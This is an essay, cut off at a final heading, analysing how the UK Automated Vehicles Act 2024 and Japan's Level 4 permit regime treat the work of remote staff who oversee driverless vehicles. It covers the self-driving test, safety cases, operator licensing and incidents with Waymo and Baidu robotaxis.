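# Remote operator duties in the UK Automated Vehicles Act and Japan's Level 4 permits

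## What a remote person does for a driverless vehicle, and two ways the law can count it

Driverless taxi and bus services still employ people, who work remotely at screens. They watch trips, help the driving software when it cannot work out how to proceed, talk to passengers, and send someone out after a breakdown or a crash. The United Kingdom and Japan both have laws covering this work. The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* provides for a licence for the companies that will oversee journeys without a driver, and Japan has had a permit for driverless services since April 2023. Lawmakers may want a remote person because they think the vehicle is too dangerous without one, or because they accept that it drives well enough alone but want somebody to be responsible for the jobs it cannot do, such as dealing with the police at the scene of a crash.

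### A stop in a live lane

At about 8:30 am on 23 January 2026, an empty taxi run by Waymo, an American driverless-car company, hit a nine-year-old girl in a school zone in Santa Monica, California. She had got out of a car in a queue and crossed the road quickly between two vehicles. The taxi, travelling at 17 mph, braked, struck her and stopped almost at once in the traffic lane. A remote agent in Novi, Michigan, then rang the emergency services and later gave the taxi directions to the kerb, where it stayed until the police came. The girl reported minor injuries. This preliminary account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, which had not determined a cause when it published in March.

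In the account, the remote agent became involved only after the impact. The automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task, did the braking and stopping. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) describes that task as steering, controlling speed, detecting and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle noticeable to others.

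Waymo classes its system as Level 4 on the 0 to 5 scale in J3016, a standard of the engineering body SAE International. From Level 3 upwards the ADS performs the whole driving task, but a Level 3 system may fall back on a human who stands ready to take over. A Level 4 system has to manage its own failures and cope by itself when the vehicle leaves its operating conditions (its "operational design domain"), which are the roads, weather, times and speeds for which the ADS is approved. It usually copes by stopping. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Wolf, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) separates the manoeuvre that brings the vehicle to a halt from the state it ends in, a stable, stationary one that minimises the risk of a crash. Here, "safe stop" means the two together.

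A safe stop lowers the risk but does not remove it. Wolf and colleagues assume in their framework that the vehicle always reaches a suitable resting state safely, which does not always happen on real roads. In April 2026, a Waymo in Mountain View, California, ran over debris and stopped in its lane with its hazard lights on, and a car hit it from behind, according to a crash report filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026), the US vehicle safety regulator. Nobody reported an injury.

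The same thing can happen to a whole fleet. On the evening of 31 March 2026, Baidu's robotaxis stalled across the Chinese city of Wuhan. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) attributed the halt to safety stops triggered by a suspected system failure. The stopped cars blocked roads, there were minor collisions, and some passengers were stuck on an expressway. Police counted more than 100 stalled vehicles and no injuries, according to the Associated Press' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan*. On the technical definition, a Level 4 system has done its job once the vehicle is standing still in a stable state, but passengers stranded on an expressway still need people to help them.

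### Who is driving at each moment

Researchers and companies use terms for remote work loosely. Shi and colleagues found that the same term can refer to different tasks, and that a single task can have several names. For legal purposes, the most useful test is who performs the driving task at a given moment.

In remote monitoring, the ADS drives while a person elsewhere follows the vehicle's state and surroundings. The person may look at camera images, fault messages, the vehicle's position or the passengers. Shi and colleagues treat monitoring as a precondition for the other forms of remote operation rather than a separate form, because it does not directly affect how the vehicle moves. It has its own name here because a statute can still make monitoring a duty in its own right.

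Remote assistance also leaves the driving with the ADS. When the ADS meets a situation it cannot manage, the person gives it information or advice so that the trip can continue. An assistant might approve a manoeuvre the ADS has proposed, suggest a path round an obstacle, or give directions to the kerb, as the agent in Michigan did. Because the ADS is still driving, the help does not have to arrive in real time, as Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues (2021) point out in *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems*.

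In remote driving, the remote person takes over some or all of the driving task and steers, brakes and accelerates in real time over a network link. They have to watch the road continuously, like any other driver. Bogdoll and colleagues argue that a Level 4 vehicle driven this way temporarily drops to Level 1 or 2, because a human is doing part of the driving. Countries differ on whether to allow remote driving, and German law still prohibited it when Wolf and colleagues wrote.

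Without steering, a person at a desk may still be able to order a safe stop, release a waiting vehicle, or switch the ADS off. These actions fit none of the descriptions above well. Wolf and colleagues call them remote intervention and group them with remote driving, as work that requires continuous supervision and gives the person a safety-critical role. The ability to order a stop deserves attention in any legal text that mentions monitoring, because it is the most obvious way for someone who is only watching to prevent a crash.

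The line between assisting and driving is also less firm than the definitions suggest. On 12 January 2026, in Austin, Texas, an empty Waymo stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The ADS prompted a remote assistance agent in Novi to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals, and the agent replied "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus, which Texas law forbids. Five other vehicles, none connected to Waymo in the account, also passed the stopped bus, and no crash occurred. The NTSB's preliminary notice, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes the agent's work as remote assistance, which fits the usual definition because the ADS did all the driving.

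Yet the agent had settled the one fact that determined whether the next manoeuvre was lawful. Five years earlier, Bogdoll and colleagues had argued that recognising and classifying objects is part of the driving task, so if a human classifies an object for the ADS, it is unclear whether the ADS is still performing the whole task. Wolf and colleagues count classification as assistance without raising this objection. A lawyer therefore cannot infer from the label "assistance" that safety is independent of the assistant.

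### When a safety case counts on a person

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) explains that a United Nations regulation on ADS, still a draft in June 2026, would require manufacturers to produce a safety case showing that the ADS is free from unreasonable risk.

A safety case counts on a human action when one of its claims would fail if nobody performed the action, or if somebody performed it late or wrongly. Take the claim that a vehicle will almost never pass a school bus that is loading children. Let *q* be the share of encounters in which the ADS sends a question to a remote assistant, *e* the share of those questions that get a wrong answer of the dangerous sort, and *r* the share of the remaining encounters in which the ADS passes the bus by its own mistake.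 If the vehicle always follows the answer, the overall rate of unlawful passing is

*qe* + (1 − *q*)*r*.

With invented figures of 10% for *q*, 2% for *e* and 0.05% for *r*, the rate is 0.245%, or about one encounter in 400. Roughly four-fifths of that comes from the human answers, so a developer could not justify a claim of one in 1,000 by improving the software's own judgement alone. The developer would need evidence about the assistants (their training, error rate and the picture quality on their screens) or would have to send them fewer questions.

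A wrong answer from a remote person can lead a vehicle to pass unlawfully. If the vehicle waits for a reply, a missing answer does not add to the rate of unlawful passing, though it leaves the vehicle standing in the road. A safety case may therefore depend heavily on the person being right without depending on a quick response. In Austin, the vehicle had already stopped, so safety depended on the agent's accuracy, regardless of what Waymo may have assumed about it in its safety case.

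### Mitigation and function

The law can count a remote person's work as a safety mitigation or as an accountable service function. A safety mitigation is a human action that the safety case relies on to prevent or reduce harm. An accountable service function is a task that the law requires someone to perform in running the service, whether or not the safety case relies on it.

Much of the work in a control room has little to do with driving. Wolf and colleagues list talking to passengers about delays, dealing with police officers and fire crews, answering emergency calls from inside the vehicle, arranging a replacement, and recording what happened. They assign most of these jobs to a fleet manager, who looks after many vehicles, while a separate remote operator helps one vehicle at a time. If remote help fails, a field operator goes out and moves the vehicle manually. In its *Statement of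 Safety Principles Call for Evidence*, published in June 2025, Britain's Department for Transport similarly described the future licensed operator as responsible for "non-driving related" tasks, such as roadworthiness and breakdown response.

A non-driving task can be both an accountable service function and a safety mitigation. A statute might oblige the operator to recover broken-down vehicles simply because someone has to, which makes recovery an accountable service function. If the developer also assumes in its safety case that no vehicle will stand in a fast lane for more than ten minutes, and calculates the risk of a rear-end collision on that basis, recovery within ten minutes is a safety mitigation too. The call to the emergency services in Santa Monica could also be both. It came too late to affect the collision, but an ambulance can reduce the harm that follows one, and a developer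 might or might not count that reduction in its safety case.

The two categories overlap because they are defined in different places. The developer's safety case determines which tasks are mitigations, while legislation determines which are accountable service functions. A task can therefore be a mitigation that no statute mentions, as when a developer relies on remote answers about school buses. This combination should worry regulators most, because the public is relying on work that nobody in particular is accountable for.

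### Four questions for a legal text

Statutes do not come with their duties sorted in this way, and words like "monitor" or "oversee" could belong to either. Four questions help.

*Does approval of the vehicle depend on the person acting in time?* If the regulator would refuse approval on learning that nobody was watching, the law relies on the watcher for safety. The UK Act seems not to do so for driving itself, because the test in section 1 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* is whether a feature of the vehicle makes it capable of travelling autonomously, "safely and legally". This question matters more than the other three because it directly addresses what the approval assumes. The others provide indirect evidence, which is useful where the approval rules are vague or don't cover the point.

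Duties differ in what triggers them. A duty to step in when a hazard appears leaves only seconds to act, so it makes sense only if someone is already watching. A duty that begins when the vehicle has stopped, or when a passenger presses the help button, allows minutes and looks more like a service function. Duties to detect problems are harder to classify. One objective the UK Act sets for operator licensing is that the operator should have "general responsibility for the detection of, and response to, problems" during a journey. An operator with that responsibility cannot wait for someone to report a fault, but the phrase does not require a person to watch the vehicle, so software that raises an alert might be enough.

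The law can place a duty on a company or on an individual. A company can meet its duty with software, shifts and contractors, but an individual's attention is limited. Wolf and colleagues cite an argument from earlier research that one person cannot support a single vehicle and oversee a whole fleet at the same time. Japan's law requires a particular person, the designated supervisor, to keep watch. This suggests that the watching matters for safety but doesn't prove it, because lawmakers also name individuals so that there is someone to train, question and blame.

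One way to tell how the law counts the duty is to look at what happens when nobody performs it, for example because the person on watch has left the desk. A rule that the vehicle must then stop suggests that legislators regarded the watching as a condition of safe running, although they may equally have worried about passengers with nobody to call. A rule that lets the vehicle carry on, and fines the company or suspends its licence afterwards, fits an accountable service function better. The size of the penalty proves little by itself, because legislators punish some failures severely for the harm they cause and others because they are hard to detect.

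### Where the two regimes stand

Japan's permit regime is in force, so its duties already bind permit holders. The UK Act received Royal Assent on 20 May 2024, but its main provisions are not yet in operation. After the June 2026 consultation opened, the law firm CMS still expected full implementation in the second half of 2027 (*UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*), and the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme* also gives 2027. The regulations that will set out the licensed operator's duties are still being developed. The Department's December 2025 call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, sought views on operator licensing among other things. The safety principles for judging vehicles are also a draft, which ministers intend to lay before Parliament in 2027, according to Lightwood (2026)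 in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*. Since May 2026, companies have been able to apply for a separate permit to carry passengers without a driver. London's first robotaxi service did not use this permit and kept a human in the driver's seat, as Popa (2026) reported in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*. In October 2026, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* found that no fully autonomous passenger service had yet launched in Europe.

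## The UK self-driving test: a vehicle that needs no one watching it

Section 1 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* contains the "self-driving test", which determines whether the UK can approve a vehicle on the basis that someone is watching it remotely. The Secretary of State for Transport can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if the minister considers that it passes, and cannot authorise any vehicle until a statement of safety principles takes effect.

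### Section 1 clause by clause

The test in subsection (2) has two parts. Somebody must have designed or adapted the vehicle intending a "feature" to let it travel autonomously, and that feature must make the vehicle capable of doing so "safely and legally". A feature is a combination of mechanical or electronic operations that the vehicle's equipment performs. A car might have one feature for motorways and another for car parks. The equipment does not have to be on board, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024), which give connected infrastructure as an example. The equipment used to pass the test can therefore include a remote computer, but not a remote person.

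Subsection (3) bases the assessment on the places and circumstances in which the vehicle is meant to travel. A vehicle might pass for motorways in daylight and fail for everything else, and the authorisation has to specify where and when it passes. These limits are the legal counterpart of the operating conditions that engineers define.

Subsection (5) defines "autonomously" by two conditions, both required. First, the vehicle's equipment, not an individual, must be controlling it. Subsection (6) limits "control" to control of the vehicle's motion. Second, no individual may be monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving of the vehicle". The second condition matters most for remote staff because it covers people who never touch a steering control.

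"Safely" and "legally" are matters of degree. Under subsection (7), a vehicle travels safely if it travels to an acceptably safe standard, and legally if it has an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. A traffic infraction is something that would be an offence or incur a penalty charge if a human driver did it.

The monitoring condition is oddly drafted. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 covers a vehicle that "does not need to be monitored", but the 2024 wording depends on whether somebody *is* monitoring. On a literal reading, a vehicle that needs no monitoring would stop travelling autonomously whenever a cautious company had someone watch its camera feed. This probably does no harm, because the test in subsection (2) is what the vehicle is capable of, and a vehicle can be capable of travelling safely unwatched while somebody watches it. The Department for Transport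 also reads the condition in terms of need. Under its notes, a vehicle fails if an individual is "required to monitor" it to keep it safe or legal. But the notes are not part of the Act, and Parliament has not endorsed them.

### What the test does to a safety case

A remote person who must watch and react at once cannot be what makes the vehicle pass. Suppose that a vehicle with nobody watching has *c* serious collisions per million miles, and that an attentive watcher would prevent a share *w* of them. The rate with the watcher is

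*c*(1 − *w*).

If *c* were 2, *w* were 60% and the minister would accept a rate of 1 (all invented figures), the rate with the watcher would be 0.8, which looks acceptable. The vehicle would still fail, because the test concerns how it travels when nobody is watching, and that rate is 2. The developer would have to improve the software, or confine the vehicle to easier roads, until *c* was 1 or lower. The company may keep the watcher, but its safety case has to show that the vehicle is safe enough with *w* set to zero.

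One reason not to rely on *w* is that it is hard to keep high. Human factors research shows that people find it harder to monitor a task passively than to take an active part in it, and that they respond poorly once their attention has wandered. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, the official law reform bodies whose review led to the Act, called this the "problem of passivity" in the summary of their 2022 joint report. The full report also notes that remote operators may struggle to judge distance from flat screens, that screens can dull the sense of urgency, and that a variable delay on the link can harm performance even more than a constant one.

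The law allows for some human response. Some vehicles will have a "user-in-charge", a person on board who can take the controls but need not watch the road. Section 7 provides for these vehicles to issue a "transition demand", a request to take over within a set time. The vehicle must keep driving safely in the meantime and deal safely with a failure to respond. The Commissions accepted that the person's response to a clear and timely demand could form part of the safety case. They distinguished being receptive to an alert from monitoring, because the system has to detect the problem and the person has to notice only the alert.

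### How the Law Commissions changed their minds

At first, the Commissions did not want to apply the monitoring condition to remote staff. In a December 2020 consultation paper, they proposed that a vehicle should not count as self-driving if someone was steering and braking it remotely, but should count as self-driving under every other form of remote operation. They provisionally included vehicles whose remote assistant does not steer or brake but watches the vehicle's movement and surroundings on a screen, though they recognised that this was a grey area.

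The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles Consultation Paper 3* (2022), an analysis of the responses, reports that 51 of the 70 people and organisations that answered agreed, five disagreed and 14 answered "other". Supporters were mostly concerned about who would be blamed. The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents feared that the law might otherwise label a low-level employee a "driver" and punish them for the organisation's faults.

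Despite the headline figure, there was a good deal of opposition to the second half of the proposal. The insurer NFU Mutual found it counterintuitive to include monitored vehicles when the basic idea of self-driving was that nobody had to monitor. Cycling UK was wary of shifting liability away from culpable remote operators. Two developers of automated driving technology, Waymo and Mobileye, also wanted a stricter test. Waymo argued that if a human performs any part of the driving task, from inside or outside the vehicle, the ADS is not performing all of it. Mobileye argued that giving a control room duties to supervise the driving would in effect make the vehicle remote-controlled. The law firm BLM drew the most useful distinction, between a person who has to monitor the vehicle and one who merely responds to its alerts.

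These arguments persuaded the Commissions, who concluded in their joint report that the test should be the same whether the person monitoring is inside or outside the vehicle. A vehicle that relies entirely on remote staff to monitor the road and intervene in emergencies would count as remote human driving and fall outside their scheme. Their recommended test requires each feature to be able to drive safely and legally with nobody watching the road, the vehicle or its driving.

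The Commissions also dropped the word "supervise", which the consultation paper had used to describe the future licensed operator's proposed duty towards its vehicles. Waymo and the British developer Wayve had pointed out that engineers use that verb for what a human driver does with driver assistance switched on. The Commissions replaced it with "oversight" and explained in the summary that oversight does not require staff to monitor the driving environment.

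The Commissions' answer treated watching from the driving seat and watching from a desk consistently. Parliament then adopted different wording from what they had recommended, and neither version lists the arrangements that count as monitoring.

### A watcher with a stop button

A vehicle fails the test if its safety case needs a person in a control room who follows that one vehicle's cameras for the whole trip and can press a button to halt it. The Law Commission's later advice to government, *Remote Driving* (2023), contains almost the same example, in which automation steers while a remote human monitors the road and applies an emergency brake if a hazard arises. For the purposes of that advice, the Law Commission counted anyone who monitors with a view to "immediate and safety-critical intervention" as a driver. Pressing the button may not amount to control of the vehicle's motion, since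 the ADS may carry out the stop itself, but breaching the monitoring condition is enough for the vehicle to fail.

The Act has similar wording but omits "safety-critical", which makes some cases harder. Suppose an attendant watches the passenger cabin by camera and can stop the vehicle if someone collapses. On a literal reading, the vehicle is not travelling autonomously, because the attendant is monitoring it and is ready to intervene in the driving immediately. The better reading is that the vehicle passes the test, because it could drive just as safely with the camera off.

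Section 1 also does not define "immediate" or indicate how steadily a person must look at a vehicle to be monitoring it, so a worker who glances at 30 vehicles in turn might or might not qualify. The Commissions' consultation gives some guidance by describing remote assistants as people who do not need to react to potential hazards in real time. A developer's claim that the worker with 30 vehicles will catch hazards as they develop relies on real-time reactions, so it should fail for the same reason as the stop button. It would also be weaker than the stop-button claim, because the worker is looking elsewhere most of the time.

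### An answer to the vehicle's question

A vehicle that sends a request for advice usually satisfies both conditions, because nobody has to watch it before the request and the ADS carries out the manoeuvre afterwards. In 2022 the Law Commission tentatively proposed that a remote assistant who only advises the system is not a driver. Developers had told the Commissions that assistants would identify unexpected objects or approve manoeuvres that need human judgement, such as mounting the pavement at low speed to let an emergency vehicle through.

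The Law Commissions knew that a remote assistant's advice could be dangerous. They cited an example from an engineering standard, in which an assistant identifies an object in the lane as an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. The bag, they pointed out, might contain concrete. To address this risk, they wanted to make sure that the operator trains and equips its staff properly and does not give them too many vehicles. They did not suggest that a vehicle fails the self-driving test because its assistants can make mistakes.

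In its response to the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, the law firm Burges Salmon argued that a vehicle can ask for help and still be driving itself if its safety does not depend on a positive answer, because it defaults to a safe stop without one. This approach does not address wrong answers, such as the reply that sent the Waymo in Austin past the school bus.

Section 1 can be read in two ways when a vehicle asks a remote assistant for help. The vehicle must be capable of travelling safely and legally "by means of" its feature, and a feature consists of operations by equipment. On a strict reading, the equipment alone must be good enough, so a developer cannot rely on accurate assistants to make up for what the ADS cannot recognise. On a looser reading, asking a question and acting on the reply are themselves operations by equipment, and the assistant is a source of information,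 much like a traffic light.

The Commissions leaned towards the strict view. They reported, apparently with approval, that a vehicle is self-driving only if it determines its own safe path and does not simply implement remote instructions. One respondent, P3 Mobility, wanted the ADS to check whether each instruction it received was safe and lawful. This is a sensible safeguard when an assistant suggests a route round roadworks, because the ADS can check the route for obstacles. It is much less useful for questions of classification, such as whether a bag is empty, because the ADS needs the assistant's answer only when it cannot classify the object itself, and so it has no way to check that answer.

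A remote assistant who is there to give advice may also have to monitor the vehicle if it needs help quickly. If the vehicle sends a request while still moving and needs a reply within two seconds, someone must already be watching. The assistant must also monitor the vehicle if they have to watch it edge round an obstacle, ready to stop it. In both cases, the person is monitoring with a view to immediate intervention, and a vehicle that relies on this to be safe fails the self-driving test for that part of the journey. The rest of the journey could still pass, because the test applies to particular places and circumstances. The Commissions expected some vehicles to drive themselves in most conditions and hand over to a remote driver in a few. They expected the operator to explain in its licence application how it would do this safely.

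### Help after the vehicle has stopped

The wording most clearly permits a person to respond after the vehicle has stopped. By then the ADS has finished driving, and the person might talk to passengers, call the police or send a recovery truck, none of which requires anyone to have watched the journey.

The stop itself must still be acceptably safe, but the Law Commissions did not set a high minimum. When a user-in-charge failed to take over, they expected the vehicle to make at least a controlled stop in lane with its hazard lights flashing, and they left regulators free to require more. They rejected a rule that the vehicle must always leave the active lane, arguing that on motorways without a hard shoulder such a rule would hold the ADS to a higher standard than a human driver.

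If the minister accepts the same minimum for vehicles with nobody in charge on board, a vehicle could pass the test and still end up as an obstacle in fast traffic. The remaining danger would then depend partly on how quickly people responded. A developer could count on recovery within ten minutes without relying on anyone to monitor the driving, so the Act allows a safety case to include some human help, but not help that depends on constant attention and instant reactions. Section 1 does not make clear whether the risk from a stationary vehicle is part of how safely it "travels", and the regulations or the safety principles could usefully settle this.

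### The company that must keep the vehicle passing

A vehicle that passes the test when it is authorised may fail it later, after a software update or a change to the roads. Section 6 therefore requires the minister to ensure that every authorised vehicle has an authorised self-driving entity (ASDE) at all times. The Commissions expected the ASDE to be the manufacturer, the software developer or a partnership between them. A public register will list each vehicle's ASDE.

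The ASDE is to have "general responsibility" for ensuring that the vehicle continues to satisfy the self-driving test through its authorised features. It must also be of good repute and good financial standing, and be competent to meet the requirements placed on it. The minister is to pursue these objectives through detailed requirements, so the Act itself does not list an ASDE's daily duties. The Commissions had recommended duties such as supplying updates, keeping the vehicle compliant with road rules and giving regulators data.

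The vehicle must pass the test "by virtue of its authorised automation features", so human monitoring cannot make up for a fault in those features. If the software starts to misjudge a new type of junction, the ASDE must repair the feature or agree with the minister to remove those junctions from the authorised locations. Hiring people to watch vehicles approach them might be a prudent stopgap, but it would not meet the ASDE's responsibility, because the vehicle still could not pass the test.

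Under section 8, the minister can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation without the ASDE's agreement if the vehicle no longer passes the self-driving test in all its authorised locations and circumstances, if it has not met an authorisation requirement, or if it has committed a traffic infraction. The last ground matters for remote assistance because a separate company, the licensed operator, may employ the assistants and answer for problems during the journey. If one of its assistants gives a wrong answer that causes the vehicle to commit an infraction, the minister can still act against the ASDE's authorisation. An ASDE therefore has good reason to care about the quality of remote staff it does not employ, even where its safety case does not rely on them.

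### Careful and competent drivers, and the draft principles

Section 2 requires the minister to publish principles for judging whether a vehicle can travel autonomously and safely. In setting them, the minister must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and that road safety in Great Britain will be better than it would be without these vehicles. Careful and competent drivers are a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

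The draft that the Department for Transport published on 17 June 2026 would require self-driving vehicles to at least match careful and competent drivers. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence had wanted a higher standard. The Department answered that nobody had defined one, and that it might delay vehicles that would save lives. It also declined to set a numerical target, because early British deployments will be too small to show whether a vehicle has met one.

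To support its case, the Department cited Waymo research on 56.7 million miles driven in the United States without a human behind the wheel, which found an 85% reduction in serious-injury crashes. This is encouraging evidence about driverless services, but weaker evidence about whether a vehicle would pass the UK test. Waymo uses remote assistants, so the figure presumably reflects the ADS together with any advice it received. Assistants probably had little influence on most crashes, which happen too fast for them to advise the vehicle, but a British assessor would need to know how often the vehicles requested help and what would have happened without it.

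All ten principles in the draft concern the vehicle. For example, it should obey traffic law and detect and respond to hazards. Principle 9 comes closest to addressing remote help. Under it, the vehicle should operate autonomously only within its design limits, recognise those limits, and have a suitable strategy for when it may exceed them. The draft does not specify whether that strategy may include asking a person for help.

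None of the ten principles in the ministerial statement requires the vehicle to drive without human monitoring. After respondents raised this, the Department for Transport considered adding a separate principle, but decided that readers could reasonably understand it as "implicit" in the statement. The rule still applies, because section 1 of the Act contains it and a ministerial statement cannot remove it. But the Department missed a chance to explain it. The principles describe behaviour that an examiner could observe on the road, and a vehicle that recognises a hazard by itself looks the same from outside as one that has just been told about the hazard by a control room. Guidance on how to treat this kind of remote help would make it easier for developers to decide what they may put in a safety case.

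The Department invited comments on the wording of every principle, so the text may change. Under section 2, the first statement takes effect only if both Houses of Parliament approve it.

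## The UK operator licence for journeys without a driver

The authorised self-driving entity (ASDE) is responsible for how a vehicle drives. The UK Act makes the licensed operator, which it calls the "no-user-in-charge operator", responsible for other problems, such as a passenger falling ill or a breakdown in a bus lane. Sections 12 and 13 give ministers the power to create the licence, and no company has an operator's duties until they do.

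### A power to make rules

Under section 12(1) of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the Secretary of State may, but need not, make regulations that license operators, impose requirements on them in connection with driverless journeys, and set up a public register. While the Act was still a Bill, a UK government policy paper listed the licensing scheme among the main powers to be delegated to ministers.

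A minister who makes regulations must design them to meet the following objectives as far as reasonably practicable. The operator should have "general responsibility" for detecting and responding to problems during a journey it oversees. It should also be of good repute and good financial standing, and be capable of competently meeting any requirements the regulations impose for that purpose. Because these objectives bind only the minister, a stranded passenger could not rely on section 12 to show that an operator had broken the law.

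Ministers could turn the general responsibility into a broad duty or list particular tasks, such as answering passengers' calls within a set time. The choice matters when something unforeseen happens. Suppose a passenger has a stroke and cannot call for help, and nobody notices for an hour because the vehicle has no cabin camera. Under a broad duty, a regulator could argue that the operator had failed to detect a problem. If the regulations only listed tasks and did not require cabin cameras, the operator might have complied with the law.

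The licence applies to "no-user-in-charge journeys". A journey qualifies if the vehicle has an authorised feature for driving with nobody in charge on board and, at any point, either that feature is engaged or nobody inside is controlling the vehicle. The whole journey then counts. If a driver takes a lorry from its depot to a lay-by, engages the feature and gets out, the drive to the lay-by is included. Because the definition refers to control by somebody *in* the vehicle, it also covers stretches where a person steers remotely. It does not cover a car that has no authorised feature and is driven remotely for the entire journey.

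Under section 12(3), an operator "oversees" a journey if the regulations place requirements on the operator in respect of that journey. This is a legal status, so a journey would still be overseen if everyone left the control room, although the operator might then be in breach of its duties. In ordinary English the word suggests watching, but here it does not indicate how closely anyone has to watch.

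Under section 13, the regulations may cover applications, fees, appeals, renewal, suspension and withdrawal, and may give functions to the traffic commissioners, who already license bus and lorry operators. The regulations may also require an operator to comply with conditions attached to its own licence, so the regulator could set different remote staffing duties for a small airport shuttle and a city-wide taxi fleet.

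The tests of repute and financial standing are more familiar because bus and lorry operators already face them. In its December 2025 call for evidence, the Department for Transport suggested looking at an applicant's criminal convictions and whether it had misled regulators anywhere in the world. For financial standing, it suggested evidence such as audited accounts and credit ratings. Financial standing matters for remote operation because an operator has to pay for a control room even when no vehicle needs help. Competence is harder to assess in advance because ministers have yet to write the requirements for judging it under the Act.

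### The duties the Law Commissions had in mind

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission first proposed an operator licence for passenger services only. They later extended the idea to every vehicle that travels without a driver or user-in-charge, including snow ploughs. According to their analysis of responses, 58 of the 74 people and organisations that responded to this wider proposal agreed with it.

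In their 2022 joint report, the Commissions described two groups of duties. "Oversight" duties relate to a particular journey and include advising the ADS about an obstruction, managing emergencies, dealing with the police, paying tolls and checking that a load is secure. Under the second group, the operator might have to maintain and insure the vehicle, install software updates and protect it from cyber-attack. The Commissions did not insist on a remote control room, so somebody could oversee a driverless refuse lorry while walking beside it, and car park staff could oversee vehicles that park themselves there.

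They had consulted on a similar list, and 60 of the 76 respondents wanted operators to have all the duties on it. The law firm Mills & Reeve wanted only the duties needed for safe use, because heavy duties could make services less affordable for disabled people. Nova Modus, another respondent, opposed a duty to supervise because it thought this would set unrealistic standards for the remote connection.

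The Commissions decided against giving every operator the same duties. The applicant would submit a safety case, and the regulator would then write suitable responsibilities into its licence. If the ASDE and the operator were separate companies, the ASDE would have to specify what overseeing its vehicles safely involved. The authorisation authority would approve this specification, and the operator would have to show how it would meet the specification.

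This arrangement would address the risk that a developer relies on work nobody is legally required to do. An ASDE that counted on vehicles being recovered quickly from fast roads would have to say so, and the regulator could make a time limit a condition of the operator's licence. Sections 12 and 13 allow ministers to create such a scheme but do not require it.

| Recommended in 2022 | Position in sections 12 and 13 |
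|---|---|
| Good repute and appropriate financial standing | Objectives for the regulations |
| Professional competence, shown through a documented safety management system | Competence is an objective; no mention of a safety management system |
| Operations run from a centre in Great Britain | No mention |
| A safety case with each application | No mention, but regulations may set the content of applications |
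| Responsibilities written into each licence | Regulations may require compliance with individual conditions |
| A licence lasting five years at first | Regulations may cover expiry and renewal; no period given |

The Act does not require an operating centre in Great Britain, which could prove important because remote assistance works over long distances. Waymo's agent in Michigan, for example, dealt with taxis in California and Texas. The Commissions wanted centres in Great Britain because a regulator would find it extremely difficult to inspect a centre overseas or enforce the licence there. Ministers could still add the requirement by regulation.

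### Monitoring a vehicle's status

Questions 36 to 61 of the Department for Transport's call for evidence cover the operator licence. The department was gathering information, not proposing rules, but its explanations show that officials expected an operator to have to "monitor the status" of its vehicles and their journeys, which section 12 does not mention. Oversight could include tracking each vehicle's location, projected journey, occupants and load.

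This sort of monitoring is compatible with the self-driving test, which rules out relying on a person to watch and intervene immediately in the driving. An operator can follow a fleet on a map and receive fault messages without anyone being ready to brake. The developer Wayve had asked the Commissions to distinguish passive observation of fleet movements and sensor health from active supervision, such as routing vehicles around an accident.

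The Department also suggested that operators might hold "general responsibility for their being operated safely". This is broader than the responsibility for "non-driving related" tasks that it had described six months earlier. If heavy rain is about to flood part of a city, the ADS should recognise water on the road and stop, but an operator that reads the forecast can withdraw the fleet an hour beforehand. That decision may prevent a crash, and it does not require anyone to watch the view through a windscreen or react in seconds. A developer could count on it in a safety case without relying on the kind of monitoring that the self-driving test rules out.

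The technology trade body techUK said little about how an operator should detect problems. It argued in its response to the Department, *Call for Evidence* (2026), that ministers should judge applicants only on an operator's core functions and should not repeat checks made when approving the vehicle. The Chartered Institution of Highways and Transportation, a professional body for people who plan and run roads, focused on the consequences of poor oversight. It wanted operators to be liable where inadequate monitoring or remote assistance contributes to an incident.

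### Passengers with nobody at the front

A taxi driver can see that a passenger has collapsed or that one passenger is threatening another. The Department asked what should replace this oversight in a driverless vehicle, including how operators and authorities should prevent and respond to crimes such as sexual assault.

Respondents to an earlier Law Commissions consultation thought it essential that passengers be able to talk to a person. This includes passengers with hearing loss or cognitive impairments, so a microphone and a loudspeaker will not be enough. The Chartered Institution of Highways and Transportation wanted clear standards for confirming the journey, giving voice commands and getting out in an emergency. techUK mentioned vehicle design, monitoring, alarms and staff training, and pointed to the reporting and prevention rules for private hire cars, but left it to the government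 to make proposals. The London Assembly Transport Committee reported in October 2026 that it had heard no convincing plans for passengers facing assault, coercion or a medical emergency.

Coercion is especially difficult to design for. A frightened passenger may not dare to press a help button, and an abuser sitting beside them can also use a control that lets passengers change the destination. Cabin cameras reduce privacy but might reveal more, though only if software or a person recognises what is happening.

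Most of this work is an accountable service function, since it has no effect on how well the vehicle drives. It is not yet settled which licence or permit would impose it. In a consultation on the separate passenger permit, the UK government said the permit would continue alongside the operator licence once the Act was fully in operation, although the licence would take over some issues. techUK wanted to keep passenger obligations in the permit and avoid duplicating them. Avoiding duplication is reasonable, but the people drafting each set of rules may assume that the other set covers frightened passengers.

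### Can assistance be non-critical?

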